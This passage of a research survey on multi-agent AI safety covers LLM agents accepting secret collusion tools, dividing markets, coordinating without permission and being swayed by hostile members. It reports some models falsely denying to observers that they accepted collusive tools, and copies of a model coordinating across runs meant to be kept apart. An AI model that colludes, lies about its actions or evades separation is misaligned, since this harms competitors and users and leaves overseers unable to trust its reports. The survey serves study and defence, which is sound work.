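A cartel can emerge gradually, which makes it hard to say when an agent chose to join. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, made the choice a single yes-or-no decision. Four agents played either Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a shared river clean. The researchers offered one player a tool, either a private channel to one other player or a series of strategic hints for the pair. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

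Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer so that it still promised private, exclusive access but no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

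Four newer models also responded to the wording. The table gives the percentage of 50 offers that each model accepted in Liar's Bar.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

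Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right response in every case. That is debatable for the neutral offers, because a card game may legitimately include private messages and little in the wording suggests that others would object. But someone who wants agents to collude is unlikely to describe the tool as unfair, so a model that refuses only when it is described that way offers little protection.

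Other changes to the prompt also affected how often models accepted. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, the larger and commercial models among the original twelve accepted no more than 16% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but did not change the rate for the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel in the basic test, but did so only 20% of the time when told that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision.

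To see how agents use the tools, the researchers let four small models continue playing. In Liar's Bar, only the next player may challenge a claim, so a promise not to challenge protects a partner's bluffs. About 74% of the secret messages contained such a promise. With the secret channel, players challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. The larger models did not take part in this stage, so the study measured how willing they were to accept a tool but not how well they would use it.

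A single unwilling agent can prevent many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. If the observer could check the record, the models almost always told the truth. If the observer could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a collusive tool every time it had accepted one, the two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so its false reports were not specific to collusion. An operator who wants to know whether agents share a private channel should therefore check the system's logs rather than ask the agents.

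### A written ban and an enforced one

A warning changed many models' answers when they faced one explicit offer. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written ban also works when collusion develops over many rounds. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. They couldn't talk to each other but could see past prices, quantities and profits. The researchers looked for market division, in which each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

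Dividing the market is profitable under the figures from the earlier study that they set out to replicate. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each has a different cheaper product. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it earns the most by selling 60 units at a price of 70, for a profit of 1,800. Dividing the market therefore raises the price by about a tenth and each firm's profit by about 356 per round.

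Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the gain from colluding,

where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty and S is the expected loss from it. Their lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 in this example, which deters if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. The highest fine took the whole profit, so a chance of about 20% would be enough.

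The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts included a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, an ordinary program monitored public market data, issued warnings and fines, and could suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing if the market recovered. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both matching and mixed pairs.

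| Rules | Severe collusion (% of runs) | Strong or severe collusion (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Written ban | 44.4 | 68.9 |
| Automatic penalties | 5.6 | 24.4 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it, possibly because the firms never faced an explicit offer to collude. They could divide the market through a series of output decisions that each looked like ordinary profit-seeking. Huang and colleagues also found that warnings often failed to stop collusion when it remained profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

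Penalties greatly reduced collusion but did not stop agents from attempting it. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It monitored the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion. That score would miss collusion in which two firms raise prices by equally reducing their output of both products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

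In this market, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as matching pairs. Mixing developers therefore did not prevent the loss of competition, which Anthropic suggested can happen because copies of a model act alike.

### Training against exploitation and training for teamwork

Developers can also try to change the agents themselves, but a remedy for one failure may worsen another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that Anthropic attributed the lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training in business skills and training to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson the behaviours disappeared. Andon Labs still found price-fixing in that model, so the change removed only some of the misconduct.

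Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times more money to fraudulent suppliers than Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic found that it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice.

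This is the pattern we would expect if the same training makes an agent both harder to cheat and more willing to cheat others. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a clean test. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's context, which made it condense its notes more often and forget more. Forgetting might account for some of the money it lost. A better test would train only one of two otherwise identical models to resist exploitation, then measure fraud losses, sabotage and collusion in both.

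Training models to work as subagents, which take tasks from an orchestrator, may lead them to collude. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another in an incident where they coordinated without permission. He adds that limits on message length may push agents towards forms of communication that are harder to monitor. If developers instead reward each agent for its apparent contribution to the group, agents may exaggerate what they did or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

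Penalising bad behaviour during training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anderson argues that if lying or colluding still earns a high reward, agents monitored by a model may only learn to do it more subtly. Training an agent to resist other agents' influence could also make it hold more firmly to its current goal, and so less willing to accept correction from people.

A model can be both wary and peaceful, however. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of the incompatible-orders runs and, in a separate Anthropic experiment, was the model least misled by a lying informant. But neither trait prevented unwanted cooperation. Anderson cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that the testers had meant to keep independent.

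## Differing risk profiles

Agents that agree about which results are better can still fail each other if one accepts risks that the other refuses. An agent's risk profile is how readily it accepts a chance of loss for a chance of gain. Owners often don't state it. Maria gave her assistant a price limit and a deadline, but didn't say whether to take a cheaper offer from a shop that delivers late one time in five.

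Economists measure an agent's risk profile by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as a given gamble. For example, a coin toss that pays 20 or nothing pays 10 on average. A risk-neutral agent would trade the toss for a guaranteed 10, a risk-averse agent would accept less, and a risk-seeking agent would want more.

### A joint project that only one agent joins

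Suppose two companies' agents must each decide whether to move their data to a shared system. If both move, each company gains 10. A company that moves alone gains 0, and one that stays put gains 6 whatever the other does. Both agents prefer 10 to 6 and 6 to 0, so they rank certain outcomes the same way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

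Let q be the probability, in one agent's view, that the other will move. A risk-neutral agent compares an average gain of 10q with a sure 6, so it moves if q is above 0.6. Now suppose the other agent values a gain by its square root, which makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. It moves only if

q × √10 > √6, or q > √0.6 ≈ 0.775.

If both agents believe that q is 0.7, the risk-neutral agent expects 7 from moving, so it moves. The cautious agent values the same gamble only as much as a sure 4.9, so it stays. The first company gets nothing and the second gets 6, although each could have had 10. Two risk-neutral agents with the same belief would both have moved, and two cautious ones would both have stayed and earned 6.

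Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a stag hunt with payoffs in the same proportions (20, 12 and 0) that succeeds only if all ten agents join. If one stays out, the other nine get nothing. If an agent thinks that each of the others will join independently with the same probability, joining is its better choice only when that probability exceeds 0.945 for a risk-neutral agent, or 0.972 for one with square-root utility.

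*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents from four model families never coordinated successfully in a stag hunt when they could not communicate. One-word messages helped, but about half of the attempts still failed. The families differ in many ways besides their risk profiles, so this result doesn't show that risk attitudes caused the failures.

The two companies' problem is miscoordination, because the cautious agent would move if it knew the other was going to. But differing risk profiles can also cause conflict. Suppose the agents must choose together, and they are uncertain only about whether the new system will work, which both think has a probability of 0.7. The risk-neutral agent wants to move and the cautious one doesn't, and they would still disagree after sharing everything they know.

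Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, keep these two kinds of uncertainty apart because other agents can change their strategies while the odds set by the environment stay fixed. One of their measures of risk aversion gives an uncertain gain u the value

−(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τu)).

When τ is close to zero, this value is the average gain, and as τ grows, the value approaches the worst possible outcome. In the two-company example, an agent with τ = 0.1 moves only if q is above 0.71, and one with τ = 0.2 only if q is above 0.81.

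### Whether risk attitude is just part of the goal

One could object that these agents had different objectives. In standard decision theory, an agent maximises its expected utility, and the curvature of its utility function represents its attitude to risk. One agent's utility was money and the other's was the square root of money, so the case would belong in the previous section, on conflicting objectives.

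The objection is formally correct for agents that fit the theory, but a separate notion of risk profile is still useful in practice. Both agents could have the same instructions and give the same answer to every question about outcomes that are certain, so an operator who checked only their goals would find no difference between them.

The remedy can differ too. Suppose an insurer promised 6 to any company that moved alone. Moving could then never leave a company worse off than staying, so both agents would move without any change in their goals, and the insurer would pay nothing. A guarantee like this would not settle a price dispute between Maria's assistant and the shop's.

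*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) adds that someone may choose a small sure sum out of caution or because they have no use for a large one, and its tests don't separate the two reasons. For example, an owner who needs exactly 600 euros for rent should want an agent that refuses to gamble it, even at good odds.

### How much current models differ

Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between sure amounts of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. They scored each model by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it valued as much as the coin toss, so a lower score means more caution. A risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 rather than 10 because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 whether it chose for itself, another AI or a person. Kimi K3 scored 9.6 for itself but 7.8 for a person, and Claude Opus 5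 scored 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person.

These differences are smaller than the one in the two-company example, where the cautious agent would value the same coin toss at 5. As a rough estimate, if one utility curve described all of Kimi K3's choices for a person, Kimi K3 would join the project at a probability a little under 0.7, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models would then choose differently only when the probability they both believed fell between those two values.

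Higher stakes can widen the gap between models' attitudes to risk. When a gamble's average payout was $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, while Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about 10% less than the average to avoid the risk. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8% less and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24% less. An owner who tests an agent with small sums could misjudge how it will handle large ones. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it valued as much as a gamble, also varied by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the options together or one at a time. Three other leading models hardly changed.

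A risky choice may also come from misjudging the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to rule this out by asking six models to rate the danger of a situation as well as act on it. The tasks were flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Because the study tested only six models, leaving out Grok 4 makes the agreement among the other five weaker evidence than it looks.

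### Poker at uniform and mixed tables

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether differences in risk profile matter once models interact. Six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, a poker game in which players bet on partly hidden cards, at six-seat tables where every player started with 1,000 chips. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, then all six played the same number together at one table.

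One poker study measured boldness by how often a model chose to bet before any shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to bet in about 45% of hands, and the three most cautious models did so in about 18% to 23%. When different models played at the same table, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already cautious, became more cautious. The other four models did not change significantly.

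| Model | Hands won against copies (%) | Hands won at mixed tables (%) | Average chips gained per win at mixed tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 30.8 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2 | 18.7 | 147 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.9 | 12.9 | 125 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 8.1 | 163 |

The win rates in the first column would be similar for any model, because six copies of the same model share the wins. Each seat must win about a sixth of the hands, or 16.7%, plus a little for split pots. Differences between models could appear only at mixed tables, where a bold player can collect the pot whenever cautious players fold.

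The table counts hands won, not overall profit. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that GPT-5.4 gained about 4,000 chips per 100 hands from the hands it won, and Gemini about 1,300. These figures leave out what each model lost in the other hands, so a bold player could win the most hands and still lose chips overall. Boldness is also hard to separate from skill, since a model may enter many hands because it overestimates its cards.

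The poker experiment is useful for safety because it shows that tests against copies of one model can hide differences that matter when different models interact. It can't show that bold agents cause harm, because poker's rules permit aggressive betting, players lose only their own chips, and the prompt stated that no real money was involved. By contrast, an agent that takes risks with customers' data exposes people who never agreed to those risks.

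Rong and colleagues also raised the larger compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200. Most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini barely changed. The researchers point out that a model may look stable because it is well calibrated or because it fails to respond to relevant signs of risk.

### When a cautious agent has a bold partner

Unlike poker players, who compete, many agents will have to make decisions jointly. Okada, Garg and colleagues studied this in November 2026 in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, comparing 400 pairs of agents with 764 people who had done the same task.

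The players looked for food at one of nine locations. The reward was the square of the location's number, so it rose from 1 to 81 points, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations. Players lost 10 points if attacked, and they had to learn the odds of an attack from experience. After 120 rounds alone, they played 60 with a partner. Each player predicted the partner's choice and then chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. The game doubled the rewards and losses and split them equally between the partners.

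All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers gave each agent a persona, a description of a character to adopt, to make it cautious, neutral or bold. They used 100 pairs for each of four combinations: bold with bold, bold with neutral, bold with cautious, and cautious with neutral.

Agents and people both moved towards their partners. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, by about 0.54 locations compared with 0.34 for the more cautious one. Among agents, the more cautious partner moved further, by 0.67 locations compared with 0.36 for the bolder one. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the researchers detected no such reciprocity among the agents.

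The cautious agents took on much more risk as a result. The predator caught them in 14.5% of rounds when they were alone, but caught pairs of one cautious and one bold agent in 41.7%. The average reward per round roughly doubled, from 7.7 to 15.9 points. This would have pleased an owner who wanted caution only to protect the score, but if an attack stood for leaked medical records, the owner would have suffered the harm that the cautious profile was meant to prevent.

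After each round, the players divided the credit or blame. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. Agents did too, but the gap was less than half as large. When a predator struck, people who had chosen the riskier location accepted 62% of the blame on average, while those who had chosen the safer one accepted 30%. Agents spread the blame more evenly, accepting 57% and 43%. This is another reason to check the logs rather than ask the agents who was responsible.

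Once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners, the agents' judgements of responsibility also did not reliably predict how far they compromised. All these results come from one older model, and strong personas may have made its behaviour more rigid than a person's.

### Stable traits or prompted roles

A single sentence in a prompt can be enough to give a model a risk profile. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) gives an example in which a model chose the hare in a stag hunt after being told it was risk-averse. A profile that a prompt can create so easily may not be a stable property of the model.

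Auctions offer a useful check because they can be designed so that a bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) had three bidders submit secret bids for an item. Each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid.

In this auction, a bidder always does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Suppose it is worth $30. Bidding $25 doesn't lower the price if the bidder wins, but it loses the item if the best rival bid is $27, which would have been worth paying. Bidding $35 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $30 and $35, and winning then costs more than the item is worth. This holds for both cautious and bold bidders, as long as they prefer more money to less.

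Zhu and colleagues told models to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, and illustrated each attitude with a coin toss. The models underbid by $2.67 on average without these instructions and by $4.71 with the risk-averse persona, which also raised the share of their written plans that used the language of risk from 29% to 99%. The risk-seeking persona made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by $8.40 but affected the other three models less. In a school-assignment task where honest rankings were also optimal, the risk-averse persona raised the error rate from 4.2% to about 18.8%.

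The personas therefore changed behaviour that a real risk attitude should not have affected. The models seem to have bid in ways that sound cautious or bold, to their own disadvantage. The researchers deliberately chose older models that still made errors; newer models bid almost exactly what the item was worth without any persona. The effect of the risk-averse persona on bids was also not significant in the researchers' strictest statistical check.

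These findings are compatible with the steady differences between models in poker, where the instructions stayed the same, because a model can have a stable default attitude to risk that a prompt overrides. An owner should therefore test the agent with the prompt and stakes it will face in use, and check that an instruction to be careful reduces the danger it is meant to reduce rather than just making the agent sound careful.

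### When every agent takes the same risk

Giving every agent the same risk profile would have saved the two companies' joint project, but it creates a danger that all the agents will fail together. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of making a disastrous bet. On average one agent will make it, whether or not their choices are linked. If the agents choose independently, all ten will make the bet in about one case in ten billion. If they always choose alike, all ten will make it in one case in ten. Similarity also weakens majority votes, because copies of a model tend to share their errors.

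Anthropic warns that a system becomes more prone to sudden collapse when all its agents make the same trade-off between risk and reward. In one experiment, it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do badly if everyone defects. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. Agents also conformed when nothing was at stake. When 30 agents started work on a game at once, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

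None of these results isolates the effect of risk profiles, because Anthropic did not measure the agents' attitudes to risk, and rapid requests may help an agent get ahead of its rivals whether it is cautious or bold. The experiments are better evidence that copies of a model act alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and often different developers, but still less than people facing the same situation.

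Using models from several developers may not restore all of that variety. Sun and colleagues found that the risk attitudes of their six models, each from a different company, spanned a much narrower range than those of 100 people. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, probably because they increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the highest. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, and its successor Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. A future system could therefore contain many agents that accept the same gambles and a few that refuse to take part.

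Similar risk profiles help agents that must all make the same choice, as in the stag hunt. Agents that share a limited resource instead need to make different choices, or need a rule that gives each of them a turn.

### From games to real harm

Very little evidence shows that differing risk profiles have harmed anyone. The agents in these experiments lost tokens, chips and points. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it behaves as an agent, and they have not yet tested whether the models' risk profiles predict unsafe actions such as breaking alignment rules. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible orders, agents damaged one another's work, but the researchers varied the models and the target languages, not the agents' attitudes to risk.

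To test the effect of differing risk tolerance directly, researchers could take copies of one model, train or instruct them to differ only in how much risk they accept, and give them joint control of a budget or a customer database. They could then count unauthorised payments, leaks and deletions in matched and mismatched groups. They would also need to record who bore each loss, because an agent that risks only its own owner's money poses a different problem from one that exposes its partner's owner to losses.

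## Adversarial intent: what one hostile member can do to a group

A reckless agent can harm its partners by accident, whereas an adversarial agent is one that somebody has built, instructed or taken over to harm other agents or their owners. Developers often put several agents on a task so that they catch one another's mistakes, but this works less well when one of them introduces errors on purpose.

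### Four sources of the same false message

Suppose the courier's agent wrongly tells Maria's assistant that it has no free delivery slots before Monday. A fraudster may have built the agent to disrupt the shop's sales. An outsider may have taken over a genuine courier's agent by hiding an instruction in a delivery note. The courier may hope to sell Maria an express delivery. Or the agent may have misread its calendar.

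Maria's Friday delivery is at risk in all four cases, and the same check against the courier's timetable would expose the false message. What happens after the check depends on the cause. A broken agent keeps making the same errors. A self-interested agent may try a subtler lie, but it will stop once lying costs more than it earns, for instance if the courier has to pay for late deliveries. An attacker who wants to do harm can keep adapting even at a loss. An agent controlled by the outsider's hidden text won't adapt by itself, but the outsider can rewrite the text. In that case the courier is also a victim and has reason to help.

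Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared a simulated broken agent with a hostile one. They simulated the broken agent by inserting errors into one member's messages, by default in a fifth of the lines. They created the hostile agent by rewriting a member's instructions so that it did its usual job but added errors its teammates were unlikely to notice. In GPT-3.5 teams, the inserted errors lowered average performance by 12.1% and the hostile agent by 11.4%. In GPT-4o teams, the inserted errors lowered it by 11.3% and the hostile agent by 18.2%.

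The GPT-3.5 saboteurs sometimes lost track of their instructions or produced no errors, so hostile instructions made a difference only when the model could carry them out. However, the researchers could not control how many errors the hostile agents made, and this may explain part of the gap.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker doesn't have to be a member of the group. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions.

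| Position | What the attacker controls | Example in Maria's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Content or services outside the system | A product review with a hidden instruction |
| User | An authorised user's access to the system | A customer account that sends the shop's assistant deceptive requests |
| Member | One or more of the participating agents | The courier's agent |
| Infrastructure | Shared components, such as the coordinator, the memory store, the message router or the monitoring system | The service that carries messages between the agents |

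An attacker can start outside the group and gain control of a member, as when hidden text in a review takes over Maria's assistant. An attacker who controls the message router can alter what honest agents tell one another without corrupting any of them.

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what it can change as well as its position. A hostile courier's agent that can only send messages is less dangerous than one that can charge Maria's card. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the attacker's position, what it can change and which property is at stake.

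*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) describes a hostile member as an "insider", an agent that reads its neighbours' messages, replies and announces decisions like any other member, but has a hidden objective. A login check won't expose an insider, because it is a legitimate member.

### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers broken, self-interested and hostile agents alike. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, apply a classical theorem about such members to language models. If f of a group's n members may be Byzantine, a procedure that guarantees agreement among the honest members exists if and only if

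n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of three therefore can't tolerate even one Byzantine member. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to buy something. B and C must agree with each other, and they must follow A's instruction if A is honest. A tells B to buy, but C reports that A said not to. Either A gave them different instructions or C is lying, and B can't tell which. B has to buy, in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, C has to follow whatever A told it. If A is the liar, B buys and C doesn't, so the two honest agents fail to agree.

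A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare what A told them with what the other two report, and follow the majority. If one of them lies about A's instruction, the other two each still have two true accounts and only one false one. If A is the liar, the other three pass on its messages honestly, so they all see the same three accounts and reach the same decision.

The theorem assumes that members act in rounds, that everyone can contact everyone else, and that every recipient knows who sent each message. The procedure may need f + 1 rounds. If some members can't communicate directly, the network must also stay connected after losing any 2f members. Unforgeable signatures relax the limit, because a liar can no longer misreport what another member said.

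The theorem also treats n and f as fixed. On an open marketplace, an attacker who can register extra agents can increase f at will. Yang and colleagues therefore think a claim about what share of hostile members a group can tolerate is incomplete without rules on who counts as a member. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 42 fixed the membership in advance.

### A majority vote of seven

Seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members but not three. This guarantees only that the honest members can agree, not that they will be right. Suppose seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time. If all seven are honest, the chance that at least four are right is

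35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.967.

If two hostile members know the right answer and always vote against it, the group chooses correctly only when at least four of the five honest agents are right, which has a probability of 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.737. With three hostile members, all four honest agents must be right, and the probability falls to 0.8⁴, or about 0.410. The table compares hostile members with broken ones that vote at random.

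| Number of faulty members | Vote correct if they are hostile (%) | Vote correct if they are broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 84.8 |

With two hostile members, the group is less reliable than a single honest agent, even though it is still within the Byzantine limit. Hostile members do much more damage than broken ones because they always push the vote in the same direction, whereas broken members sometimes vote correctly by chance and their errors partly cancel out.

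The calculation treats honest agents as independent and immune to influence, but language models often aren't independent. In a preregistered experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed its work to another. When both were copies of the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened this link.

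In the extreme case, the honest agents are always right or wrong together. The vote would then be right 80% of the time, whether the group had no hostile members or three. With none, that is down from 96.7%, and the group would be no more accurate than a single honest agent. With three, it is up from 41.0%, because the four honest agents would never split. The hostile agents could then change the result only by persuading honest agents to change their votes.

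### When hostile members change honest votes

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them repeatedly asserting the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its own answer. They used six models and three sets of questions.

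Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended on the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. A group of ten with three hostile members is just within the Byzantine limit, but on average about four of the seven honest agents ended on the false answer. With the attackers' votes added, the false answer would have a majority.

Adding honest agents barely reduced a single attacker's influence. On the same questions, 45.6% of honest agents ended on the false answer when alone with the attacker, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. The damage was also greater than the discussion showed. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

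The researchers gave the honest agents no warning about attackers and no instructions to check facts. The figures therefore apply to discussions without these safeguards, and a group with a dedicated fact-checker might do better.

### How a team's structure limits the damage

In a team that divides up its work, a hostile member's influence depends on who checks its output. Huang, Zhou and colleagues planted one faulty agent in each of six published systems. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passed its work to the next; by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents exchanged messages as equals; and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where an agent at the top directed or judged the others.

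The researchers credit the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. But the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two ways of introducing errors, and these figures don't fit an average of 5.5%. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, but it is based on only two systems per structure.

A hostile agent did more damage when it assigned the work than when it carried it out. In two of the systems, programming scores were 25.3 and 22.0 out of 100 when the assigning agent was corrupted, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 when the agent doing the work was corrupted.

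Obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because teammates who asked for a correction got older mistakes fixed as well. Teammates missed subtle errors. In one example, a false comment that a bug had already been fixed led teams to accept faulty code. When the researchers encouraged agents to challenge one another and added an inspector, the score of one linear team with a saboteur rose from 43.3 to 75.0, close to the 76.2 it scored without sabotage. The researchers did not redesign the saboteur to get past the inspector, so a determined attacker might do more damage.

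If only one agent handles a subtask, the team has no other answer to compare with that agent's. When this happened in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), the system used the lone agent's response directly as the solution, and the attack succeeded every time. With several agents on a subtask, the attack succeeded more often as the number of hostile agents increased.

A rule that requires unanimity gives every member a veto. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a stag hunt in which four players each earned 10 points if all of them hunted stag. If any player hunted hare, the hare hunters earned 3 points each and the stag hunters earned nothing. Before each round, every player broadcast one word. The researchers made one player announce "stag" and then hunt hare. This was sabotage rather than self-interest, because the player gave up a possible 10 points for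 a certain 3.

The share of rounds in which all four players cooperated fell from 77% to zero, as the rules guaranteed. The honest players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. They still did so 38% of the time in the fifth and last round, although the saboteur had betrayed them in every round. Models that tended to keep cooperating earned 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for those that tended to switch to hare for good.

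El Mir and colleagues also had the players communicate only through a central player, and told them about this arrangement. Honest players hunted stag 13% of the time when the saboteur was at the centre and 28% when an honest player was. With no saboteur, they still hunted stag only 24% of the time under this arrangement, so most of the drop came from the arrangement itself.

### Tests of agreement

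*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied whether agents can agree when they have no stake in the outcome. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. They had 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers, and the game ended early if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop.

Even without hostile members, the groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely mentioning in the instructions that hostile members might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

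The researchers then added between one and four hostile members to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one hostile member sharply reduced how often groups agreed. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule contributed to the timeouts, because if four hostile members refuse to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. Four hostile members out of twelve also exceed the Byzantine limit, but three or fewer added to the eight do not. The hostile members were also weaker than the attackers the theorem allows for, because they had to send everyone the same message.

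Anand and Pappas found the same weakness in a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running on a small Llama 3.2 model. In one set of tests, the honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs when the group had no hostile members and in one of ten when it had two. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents will follow it when left to negotiate in their own way.

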